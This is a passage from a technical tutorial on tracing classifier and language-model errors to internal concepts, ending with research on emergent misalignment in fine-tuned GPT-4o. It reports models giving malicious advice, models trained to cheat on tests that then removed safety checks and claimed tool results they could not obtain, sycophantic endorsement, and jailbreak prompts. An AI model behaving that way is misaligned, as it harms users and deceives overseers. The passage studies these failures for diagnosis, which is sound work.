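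A feature's name can also depend on the data used to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. A practitioner who names a feature from one hospital's photographs should check which photographs activate it most in another hospital's collection. If those photographs have something different in common, the name was too specific or wrong.

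A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. In convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, the activations include separate numbers for different positions in the image. Nicolson and colleagues split each CAV by position and measured the length of each part. Their CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image, although such borders can appear on any side. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the CAV more accurate but only slightly reduced this imbalance, so part of the imbalance may come from the network itself.

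Changing the layer is another revealing test. Let f be the part of the network that computes a later layer's activation from an earlier one. Adding v₁ in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later layer if, for every activation h,

f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for smooth f, this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly whenever h moves by v₁. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, even vectors they optimised to satisfy the equation satisfied it only approximately.

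Some difference between layers is harmless, since they may represent different aspects of a concept. The difference is a problem when layers disagree about whether the concept makes an answer more or less likely. To measure this, the researchers compared TCAV scores with those of CAVs trained on random images. They rated agreement from 0 (layers evenly split between scores above and below this baseline) to 1 (all layers on the same side). The average rating was 0.87 for ResNet-50 and 0.84 for Elements, but 14% and 23% of the ratings, respectively, were 0.5 or lower.

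The layers of the melanoma classifier disagree about some concepts, including rulers. One layer's CAV for rulers suggested that they make the answer "malignant" more likely, but a later layer's CAV suggested that they make it less likely. The two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one over the other. Testing only one layer would have given a clear answer without revealing the disagreement.

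### Random directions of equal length

A large enough push in any direction changes the output. To find out whether the direction matters, the analyst can repeat the test with pushes of the same length in random directions. If the results are similar, the effect comes from the size of the push.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions as a control when they suppressed three features in Qwen together: the disclaimer feature and two labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". At a strength of −500, suppressing any one of them left answers to unrelated requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. Suppressing all three sometimes produced the outline of a recipe filled with meaningless codes. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for 50 random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount. The random directions still reduced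 the variety of words by about a third.

Matching the length of the pushes is essential when several features are involved. Three perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.7, so pushing along all three is a bigger push than pushing along one at the same nominal strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features at strength 10 broke 21% of the answers to unrelated requests, while suppressing one of them at that strength broke none. Raising the strength for the single feature to 17.9, which made the pushes equally long, broke 12.5%. With 24 answers in each group, the difference between 21% and 12.5% is too small to be reliable evidence that the combination mattered. Pushes of the same length in random directions broke none of 120 answers.

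Beating a random direction does not confirm the name, because almost any direction the model uses may do so. A stricter control is another real feature. Liu and Deng switched off features whose decoder vectors pointed to particular tokens, and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. For comparison, they switched off a feature with no clear link to particular tokens, matched in length and active at the same layer and position. The named feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for named features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This is good evidence for names based on output tokens, but it does not test names for more abstract concepts.

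### Effects through a dormant pathway

A direction can produce the expected behaviour without playing any part in the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen in activation patching, which copies part of the activation from one input to another. If the inputs are A and B and v is a direction of length 1, the patch replaces B's amount of v with A's:

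h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

If the model then answers as though B had A's value of some concept, it is tempting to conclude that v represents that concept.

The smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Only h₃ carries x to the output. Although h₁ also contains x, it has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is always zero.

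Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component. Patching along v from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to work perfectly, matching the output for x = 5. But it measures the difference between the inputs through h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, which activates a pathway that the network never uses by itself.

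The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the strongest effect, because the search can find such combinations. Makelov and colleagues report a case where GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name. A search found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in a layer of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They argue that many layers are likely to contain such directions, and that patches to the residual stream are less vulnerable.

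They test for the problem by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output of the following weights. If the patch then loses most of its effect, they consider the direction an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, h₃ carries the signal, but removing that part of its direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which retains only 20% of the effect. The suspicious direction retains 40%, so the test ranks it above the genuine one. Rescaling the remaining vectors to length 1 doesn't help, because both then retain the full effect.

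Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in those layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They think the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much the gap between the two names' scores changed. That gap can shrink without changing the answer.

The two groups largely agree on the mathematics. Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion" because the extra pathway is a real property of the network. The objection is fair when the aim is to learn what the network could do or how to steer it. It is less helpful for diagnosis, because a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs cannot explain mistakes on those inputs.

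A direction is suspect if patching it changes the output more than patching the whole component that contains it. In the copying network, patching one direction within the pair h₁ and h₂ changed the output to 5, but replacing both h₁ and h₂ gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. A practitioner can make the same comparison for a direction with a large effect by copying its layer's entire activation from one input to the other. If this barely changes the answer, she should not use the direction to explain the model's mistakes.

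## Finding the concept behind a group of errors

Suppose the lesion classifier has called several hundred benign lesions malignant. If the analyst already suspects that rulers in the photographs caused the errors, she can test this directly. Otherwise, she first has to find out what the photographs have in common, and then check whether it caused the errors, because photographs can share a property that the classifier ignores.

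### Testing a suspected concept

The TCAV score, introduced by Kim and colleagues along with the CAV, measures whether a concept pushes a network towards a class. Let g(h) be the score that the later layers compute for the class from the activation h, and let v be the concept's CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity for one image is

S = ∇g(h)·v

Here ∇g(h) is the gradient of the class score, so S is positive if a small step along the CAV raises that score. The TCAV score measures how often this happens:

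TCAV = (images of the class with S > 0) / (all images of the class)

Even a meaningless CAV produces some score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random negatives. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a direction that is equally likely to raise or lower the class score. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

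Passing the test means the effect is consistent. The effect may still come from another concept, because all 500 CAVs share the same positive examples and any entanglement in them. It may also be tiny, because the score counts only the sign of S. In the two-dimensional lesion classifier, the gradient is (1, 1) for every photograph, and both "ruler" and "irregular border" have a positive dot product with it. Both concepts therefore get the maximum score of 1, and deciding which should matter requires knowledge of melanoma.

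Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV scores on a task where they could estimate the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relies on captions should do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people also judged from heatmaps, which mark the pixels that matter most to the network, whether the caption or the picture was more important. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

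A medical case shows why the analyst should choose the class carefully. A network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 often assigned grade 2 to patients who had grade 1. Kim and colleagues found that a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a high TCAV score for grade 1, and a doctor wanted the network to give it less weight when predicting grade 1. But this TCAV score only means that aneurysms raise the network's output for grade 1, which by itself would make the error less likely. To explain the error, the analyst needs to know whether aneurysms raise the output for grade 2 even more.

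### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined cases where the analyst does not know which concept to test. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, so that a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background predicted one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. They required more than 85% to switch. In the normal networks they used for comparison, fewer than 10% did.

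TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it detected the blur less reliably. When they tested only the ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of the two kinds of network. On images with a tag, heatmaps often highlighted the tag even if the network did not use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers with a shortcut, people who saw only the predictions gave a median answer of 4. People who were warned about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores gave a median of 2, and were the only group to reject these classifiers. People who saw TCAV scores, heatmaps or influential training examples without the warning gave a median of 3,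 so the explanations made them more doubtful but did not help them find the defect.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown, and proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation on this task. The negative result from Adebayo and colleagues is also limited in scope, because they simulated an unknown shortcut by using images that did not contain it. An analyst with the training data can search images that contain the shortcut.

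Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) helps with this search by sorting large numbers of heatmaps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended it to datasets the size of ImageNet, which has millions of images. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. SpRAy's heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's score for a class backwards through the layers to the pixels, roughly in proportion to what each neuron contributed. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two neurons below it contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

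SpRAy then groups the heatmaps of a class by similarity. For "malignant", most heatmaps might highlight the lesion, while one group highlights the edge of the picture, where the ruler lies. The analyst can use the photographs in that group as the positive examples for a CAV. Anders and colleagues use such CAVs to check how sensitive the network is to the shortcut and then to suppress it.

The method doesn't need any errors, which is useful because a model that relies on a shortcut still answers correctly as long as new images resemble the training data. It can also find shortcuts that are hard to detect by looking for unusual images. Anders and colleagues contrast shortcuts with backdoors, patterns that an attacker adds to images from other classes before giving them a false label. Images with a backdoor look out of place in their new class, but a photograph with a ruler usually shows a real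 melanoma, so it doesn't stand out in the same way.

A person still has to work out what each group has in common, and the result is only a suspicion, since heatmaps can highlight things that the network does not use. The switching test from Adebayo and colleagues can check it. If the analyst suspects that the network relies on rulers, she can paste one into photographs that it classifies as benign and count how many it then classifies as malignant. As a control, she can paste in a harmless object of the same size.

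### Grouping the errors

Other methods start from the model's mistakes and look for error slices, which are groups of inputs that share a property and on which the model does unusually badly. Domino (2022) represents each image with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. Domino then groups images with similar mistakes and retrieves the description that best fits each group. Because the description comes from CLIP, it may name something the classifier being diagnosed does not use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a collection of celebrity portraits, where Domino explained a group of misclassified women with the word "man".

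CB-SLICE takes its explanations from a concept bottleneck model, whose answers depend only on its predictions of named concepts. The method uses the validation images that the model gets wrong and has three steps.

**Selecting concepts.** The method measures how much the answer would change if it set one concept to absent or present. Let p be the predicted probability of the concept, and let y be the model's current class probabilities, with y₀ and y₁ the values after setting the concept to absent and present. The score is

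T = (1 − p)·KL(y₀‖y) + p·KL(y₁‖y)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and is larger the more they differ. The method averages T over the errors in each true class and keeps the ten concepts with the highest averages.

To form slices, it converts each remaining concept prediction to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the results. Each distribution is one slice, and each image gets a probability of belonging to each slice. Two extra loss terms favour slices whose members share both true and predicted concept values.

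**Naming slices.** The method again sets each concept to absent or present, this time measuring how much an image's probability of belonging to the slice changes. The concepts with the largest effects become the slice's keywords. Each keyword comes with the model's prediction for that concept, and the concept labels show whether the prediction is correct.

T gives higher scores to concepts the model predicts with less certainty, so a concept that it misreads with confidence can be dropped before the slices are formed. Suppose a lesion model predicts "malignant" with a probability of 80% when it detects a ruler and 20% when it does not. Suppose also that it first rounds each concept prediction to 0 or 1, as the models in this study do. The divergence between the two outputs is 0.83. If the predicted probability of a ruler is 60%, T is 0.4 × 0.83, or about 0.33. At 99%, T is less than 0.01.

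Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets, each with two known error groups:

- Waterbirds: land birds photographed on water and water birds on land.
- CelebA: men with blond hair and women with heavy makeup, in a task of predicting sex.
- MetaShift: cats outdoors and dogs indoors.
- MNIST-Sum: two pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add up. One is the rare pair (2, 2), and the other is (1, 1) in its usual grey, because 90% of the (1, 1) pairs in training are red.

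For each known group, the table reports results for the slice that matches it best. The first number is the percentage of the slice's ten most typical images that belong to the group, and the second is the percentage of all images in the slice that do. HiBug2 searches for combinations of up to three concepts on which the model's accuracy is below average, while k-means groups activations without regard to errors. All methods analysed the same bottleneck models, whose two parts were trained together.

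| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 83 / 76 | 84 / 66 | 91 / 86 | 100 / 95 |
| Domino | 62 / 24 | 64 / 53 | 86 / 40 | 41 / 2 |
| HiBug2 | 25 / 25 | 40 / 39 | 50 / 44 | 50 / 56 |
| k-means | 9 / 3 | 12 / 13 | 15 / 16 | 8 / 7 |

The comparison probably overstates how much the concepts help. CB-SLICE groups only the errors, while its competitors must also handle correctly classified images, and Konforti and colleagues say this is the likely reason for its lead. Judging by the accuracy figures, this advantage appears large on Waterbirds. The two known groups make up about 5% of the validation images but roughly half of the errors, so even a random sample of errors would beat most of the competing scores for whole slices. CB-SLICE also formed 8 to 15 slices per dataset, compared with 4 to 7 for Domino, and smaller slices tend to be purer. A fairer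 test would give every method the same errors and the same number of slices.

The concept lists also included the shortcuts, because the researchers had added the backgrounds for Waterbirds and "red" for MNIST-Sum. The method therefore had to select the right concept but not discover it. A practitioner who never thought of rulers would have no "ruler" concept in her bottleneck, so the method could not select it.

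Another risk of training a bottleneck model to diagnose an existing network is that the two can fail differently. On water birds photographed on land, the ordinary network was right 75% of the time and the bottleneck model in the table 64%. For dogs indoors, the figures were 76% and 42%. Before changing the original network, the practitioner should check that it makes the same errors as the bottleneck model, and for the same reason.

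### The smallest correction to a mistake

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from a single misclassified image and an ordinary network. They look for the smallest weighted sum of concept directions that would correct the answer. If h is the image's activation and v₁, v₂ and so on are the CAVs, they choose the weights w₁, w₂ and so on to minimise

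L(h + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) + α(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) + β‖w‖

L is low when the rest of the network gives the correct class a high probability. The α term pushes most weights to zero, so that the explanation includes only a few concepts, and the β term discourages large weights. The researchers scale each CAV so that one unit equals the largest amount of the concept in the CAV's training examples.

Limits on the weights keep the correction realistic. It cannot add a concept that the image already contains, remove one that is absent, or go beyond the amounts in the examples. In Case A, the benign lesion with a ruler, these limits mean that the correction has to involve the ruler. The lesion's score is 1.3, and the classifier would answer "benign" if the score fell below zero. Each unit of ruler adds 1.4 to the score, and each unit of irregular border adds 1. Removing slightly more than 0.93 units of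 ruler is enough, and the photograph contains 2. Removing only the border would take more than 1.3 units, but the photograph contains 0.5.

This calculation uses the writing directions, but the method moves along CAVs, which are reading directions. The size of a weight is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the concept contributed.

For natural images, Abid and colleagues prepared 170 concepts, with 100 positive and 100 negative examples each, and dropped two whose CAVs were less than 70% accurate. They then trained networks on 20 collections of animal pictures. In each collection, one animal appeared only with a particular object or setting, such as dogs in snow. They report that the method identified the planted shortcut from a single misclassified picture. But snow was one of the 170 concepts. If "ruler" were missing from the list for the lesion classifier, the method would have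 to correct Case A with other concepts, and its explanation would be wrong.

A correction can also fix an error without revealing its cause. Adding stripes raises the network's zebra score for most pictures, even those it misclassified because of blur. The analyst can compare the corrections for many errors with the corrections for images that the network classified correctly but with low confidence. If "more stripes" appears equally often in both groups, it is weak evidence about what caused the errors.

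### Missing, misread or misused

After finding the concept, the analyst needs to know what went wrong with it, because the repair depends on the fault. The network may not represent the concept, may detect it incorrectly, or may detect it correctly but produce the wrong answer from it. Concept-based Model Extraction, which Kazhdan and colleagues proposed in 2020, was an early way to separate these faults. It approximates a trained network with two simpler models. The first predicts concepts from the network's activations, which shows what the activations contain. The second predicts the network's answers from those concepts, which shows how the network uses them.

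A bottleneck model already has these two parts. If the misclassified images have correct concept labels, the analyst can compare the model's concept predictions with those labels, correct the wrong ones, and check whether the model then classifies the images correctly.

| Fault | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No probe can read the concept from the activations | Train the network to represent the concept, or provide images that show it |
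| Misread | The concept prediction is wrong, and correcting it fixes the answer | Add examples of the type that the model misreads, or retrain the concept predictor |
| Misused | All the concept predictions are right, but the answer is wrong | Add examples of the rare combination, or change how the answer depends on the concept |

In one slice of MNIST-Sum, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. Konforti and colleagues suggest adding training images of 3s that resemble a 2. In another slice, the model recognised both digits of the pair (2, 2) but gave the sum as 5. The training set had 25 examples of this pair, compared with 250 of most others, and the model got all the pair's validation examples wrong. Because the model already recognises the digit 2, it needs more examples of the pair rather than more pictures of the digit.

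An error can also come from a combination of concepts. In Waterbirds, the bottleneck models correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed on water, so the background alone probably doesn't explain the errors on the rest. CB-SLICE found a group of these errors in which the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that label are water birds, and none of the medium-sized birds photographed on a lake are land birds. The researchers conclude that the combination of size and background misled the model. They infer this from how often the concepts occur together in the data. Correcting the size, the background and then both would test it by showing which change fixes the answers.

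It is harder to tell whether a concept is missing from a model's activations or present but misread. If the model confuses some 3s with 2s, the analyst can train a new probe on the activations of these digits. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is there and the concept predictor failed to use it. If it fails, she can try earlier layers and then look at the images, since a blurred photograph may not show the concept. Steering cannot repair a missing concept, because nothing in the activation indicates which images need the change.

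In a bottleneck model, an error caused by a missing concept can also look like an error in the rule that turns concepts into a diagnosis. Suppose the model diagnoses lesions from only two concepts, "irregular border" and "ruler", and two lesions have the same values for both, but only one is malignant. Even if the model predicts both concepts correctly, no rule based on them can classify both lesions correctly. The analyst should therefore look for images with identical concept values and different diagnoses before trying to repair the rule.

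### Tracing errors to training examples

If a model misreads or misuses a concept because of its training data, the analyst may want to find the examples responsible. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

I = −∇L(test)·H⁻¹∇L(train)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means the training example raises the loss on the test example and is therefore harmful. The calculation avoids retraining the model once for every training example, but it is approximate and can be unstable in deep networks.

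In *CLIF*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply influence functions to bottleneck models that rate restaurant reviews. They gave wrong labels to 100 randomly chosen examples out of 1,755 in the training set, and the accuracy of five language models fell by two to three percentage points. When they set the weights of these examples to zero, accuracy returned almost to its original level. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.3%, then rose to 84.3%.

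The experiment shows that removing wrong labels helps, which was to be expected. Sun and colleagues also take it as evidence that influence functions can find misleading examples, but they already knew which 100 examples they had mislabelled, and they don't report how many of these the influence scores identified. They describe the recovery as needing no retraining without explaining how a training example's weight can affect a model that has already been trained. Anyone using the scores should also check their sign, because harmful examples have negative values in the results, the opposite of what the formula implies.

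*CLIF* also assigns an influence to each concept v_j:

I_j = (∂t/∂v_j)·(∇L·Q⁻¹∇L)

Here t is the model's output for an input, and Q plays the role of H. The second factor is the same for every concept, so the ranking of concepts for an input depends only on how sensitive the output is to each concept. This sensitivity is essentially the quantity S behind the TCAV score, and it does not connect a concept to particular training examples.

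*Concept Influence* (2026) estimates which training examples strengthened a concept in a language model. It replaces the gradient of the test loss, used in ordinary influence scores, with the gradient of the concept's activation. In a lesion classifier, the same calculation would estimate which photographs taught the model to detect rulers. The method also avoids ordinary influence scores' heavy dependence on how the test prompt is worded. Once faulty concept labels have been identified, *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses influence functions to approximate the concept predictor that retraining without them would produce.

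To trace an error this way, the analyst still needs some idea of what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues found that training images with the shortcut ranked higher when the network relied on it, provided that the test image also contained the shortcut. If the test photograph has no ruler, the analyst may get a list of ordinary lesions that gives no hint of the problem.

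## Tracing a language model's misbehaviour to internal features

An analyst can count a lesion classifier's errors because every photograph has a correct diagnosis, but open-ended text has no such labels. If someone asks a language model for quick ways to make money, many answers are acceptable, and the model may suggest freelancing on one run and robbery on the next. Researchers have to define the misbehaviour, sample many answers and grade them, usually with a second language model. They get a rate of misbehaviour instead of a list of misclassified inputs, and they have no class score to use in a TCAV test.

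Grouping the bad answers by topic may not reveal their cause either. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to write insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in the activations of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of it on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance. They asked each copy 44 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The copy trained on bad car advice suggested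 robbing a bank to make money. Copies trained on correct advice gave no misaligned answers.

The researchers suspected that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened features the model already had. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model, the version of GPT-4o that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They used this one dictionary for the models before and after the harmful fine-tuning, in four steps:

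1. Average each feature's strength over the 44 questions in both models, rank the features by how much they increased, and keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer the original model with each of these at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
3. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, use the highest one that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten features with the largest effect.
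4. Steer the misaligned models away from each feature to see whether misalignment falls, and read the texts on which the feature is most active to name it.

The ranking is needed because steering requires sampling and grading new answers for each feature, which would take too much compute for all 2.1 million.

The feature with the largest effect was number 10 in the ranking. It is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. If one picks such a prompt and an ordinary request at random, the feature is more active on the jailbreak about 96% of the time. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

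Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that subtraction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

Another experiment suggests why training on bad advice strengthens this feature. Wang and colleagues added the feature's direction to the original model's activations and measured the model's loss on the training answers. The loss fell on all the datasets of wrong advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Training can therefore make wrong advice more probable by strengthening the feature, but this also affects answers on every other topic the feature influences.

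This is better evidence than a steering test alone, because the feature is more active in the misaligned models even without steering. Its effect therefore does not depend on a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate. Its change in activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the ranking was based on nine of the same misaligned models.

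The toxic persona feature explains only part of the misbehaviour. Steering towards it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering towards the feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models showed different kinds of misbehaviour, and no model's pattern matched the effect of steering towards any single feature.

### Features that weaken

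Ranking features by how much their activation increases misses any that fine-tuning suppresses. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell the most. Many of those that could restore good behaviour relate to giving advice or answering questions. The feature with the largest drop, which the study calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active on text that explains things to consumers. In chats, its activation peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is the most active feature.

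Strengthening this feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Every other feature that restored good behaviour made incoherent answers more common. But weakening features from this group in the original model often caused little misalignment. The study concludes that the features in this group protect against misalignment, while the misaligned-persona features drive it.

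The asymmetry could also arise simply because pushing towards the assistant feature makes answers clear, neutral and practical, which would lower almost any model's misalignment score, whatever had gone wrong with it. The drop in the feature's activation during fine-tuning is better evidence that it was part of the problem. Analysts comparing two models should examine both ends of the ranking, since the most effective correction may lie along a direction that the misbehaving model hardly uses.

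### What the diagnosis added

Wang and colleagues also repaired the model trained on insecure code without using the SAE or any knowledge of the model's features. They fine-tuned it again, this time on secure code. According to OpenAI, 30 training steps with a total of 120 examples reduced the misalignment score to 0%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5% after 35 steps.

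The features were more useful for finding problems that the 44 questions missed. The table compares the misalignment score with the toxic-persona feature after different kinds of training.

| Training data | Misalignment score | Toxic-persona feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5% insecure code or bad health advice, the rest correct | 0% | clearly more active |
| Code that cheats on its tests | 0% | more active |
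| Answers and code written by people | up to moderate or high, with much incoherent text | barely active |
| Insecure code, then correct health advice | 0.5% | lower, but still above its original level |

The second row is the strongest evidence that the feature could give an early warning. The models trained to cheat scored 0% for misbehaviour on the main questions, but in three further tests, GPT-4o trained this way more often claimed results from tools it could not use, removed safety checks and invented facts about events after its training. The feature's activation had increased even though the researchers had selected it for a different kind of misbehaviour.

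The first row is harder to interpret. The feature responded when 5% of the data was bad, whereas misalignment appeared only when between 25% and 75% was bad. But these were separate models trained on different mixtures, and the one with 5% bad data might never have become misaligned, so an alarm at that level could be false. A developer who wants to use the feature as a warning needs to know how much it rises in ordinary, harmless fine-tuning.

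In the third row, the feature helped separate two problems with similar misalignment scores. Fine-tuning on some datasets written by people made GPT-4o produce garbled text, some of which the grader counted as misaligned, and harmless datasets had nearly the same effect as bad ones. Wang and colleagues think this is a different problem because the toxic-persona feature showed little activity. If so, removing wrong answers from the data would be the wrong fix. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the answers before training reduced both the garbling and the misalignment score.

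Features can also help choose data before fine-tuning. If adding the toxic-persona direction lowers the original model's loss on a dataset, training on that dataset is likely to strengthen the feature. Wang and colleagues used this change in loss to tell wrong advice from correct advice. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 examples.

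This analysis required knowing in advance what the misbehaviour was. To simulate an analyst without that knowledge, the researchers ranked features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning examples alone. The toxic persona ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100, but two of the ten important features were outside the top 1,000. An analyst could have found the toxic persona by reading 58 descriptions, but would still have needed to steer the model with these features and test its behaviour to learn that the toxic persona mattered more than the other 57.

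### Attributing one answer over another

Comparing activations requires two closely related models, and the features that change most may not cause the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses both problems with a method that needs only the misbehaving model. The method samples a bad and a good answer to the same prompt and estimates how much each feature raises the likelihood of the bad answer relative to the good one.

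Suppose we replace the amount of feature i at one token of the prompt with its average over many texts. If this makes the answer less probable, the feature was helping to produce it. Testing the replacement directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. The method instead uses a first-order estimate of the change in L, the loss on the answer:

δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ)((h − h̄)·dᵢ)

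Here h is the activation at the token, h̄ is the average activation, dᵢ is the feature's unit-length decoder direction, and g is the gradient of L with respect to h. Computing g takes one backward pass, and each feature then needs only two dot products. The first factor measures how strongly the feature could influence the answer, and the second measures how much more of it is present than usual. Without the second factor, the method would also pick out features that could have produced the answer but were absent.

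For example, if a feature is 2 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.5, then δ for that answer is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If each extra unit raises the loss on the good answer by 0.1, δ for that answer is −0.1 × 2 = −0.2. The difference, 1.2, is the feature's score for this pair. The researchers average these scores over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs, and keep the 100 features with the highest averages.

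Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations in the formula are identical and only the gradients differ. The score therefore shows which features active during the prompt made the bad answer more likely. It misses any feature that becomes active only once the model starts writing.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. The first had been trained on inaccurate health information and showed emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they compared the 100 features chosen by attribution with the 100 whose activation differed most between that model and a separate, well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from the misbehaviour, and their average effect was larger.

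Attribution should have some advantage here, because it selects features that strongly influence the output, and the test favours those features. The result is still useful in practice because steering tests are the most resource-intensive part of the search, and a better list of candidates means fewer wasted tests.

Steering a well-behaved model with the same feature raised misalignment by 53% and undesired endorsement by 40%, in both cases more than any other candidate did. The researchers call the feature "provocative" because steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory text, although the texts that activate it most are long political arguments. The two problems may share a cause, even though a developer would probably have treated them as separate. Strong, dramatic language may also simply raise both scores.

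The estimate assumes that the gradient stays about the same between the feature's actual amount and its average. When the gradient changes, averaging it over several points in between gives a better estimate but takes more computation. The formula also measures each feature with its decoder vector, a writing direction, so it can attribute part of the score to a feature that is absent. Applied to the lesion classifier in Case B, with an average activation of zero, it would attribute 1.4 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points, to the ruler, although the photograph has no ruler.

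### Searching the training data for quirks

If a model learned its misbehaviour from its training data, an analyst can look for the cause there. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use SAE features to label large collections of text. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model with a dictionary of about 65,000 features, and record which features are active anywhere in the text. Llama only reads the data, so its features describe the texts and not the inner workings of the model trained on them.

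To find unexpected patterns, they look for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log(p₁₂ / (p₁p₂)) / (−log p₁₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts with each feature, and p₁₂ is the share with both. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Jiang and colleagues ignore pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those are expected to go together.

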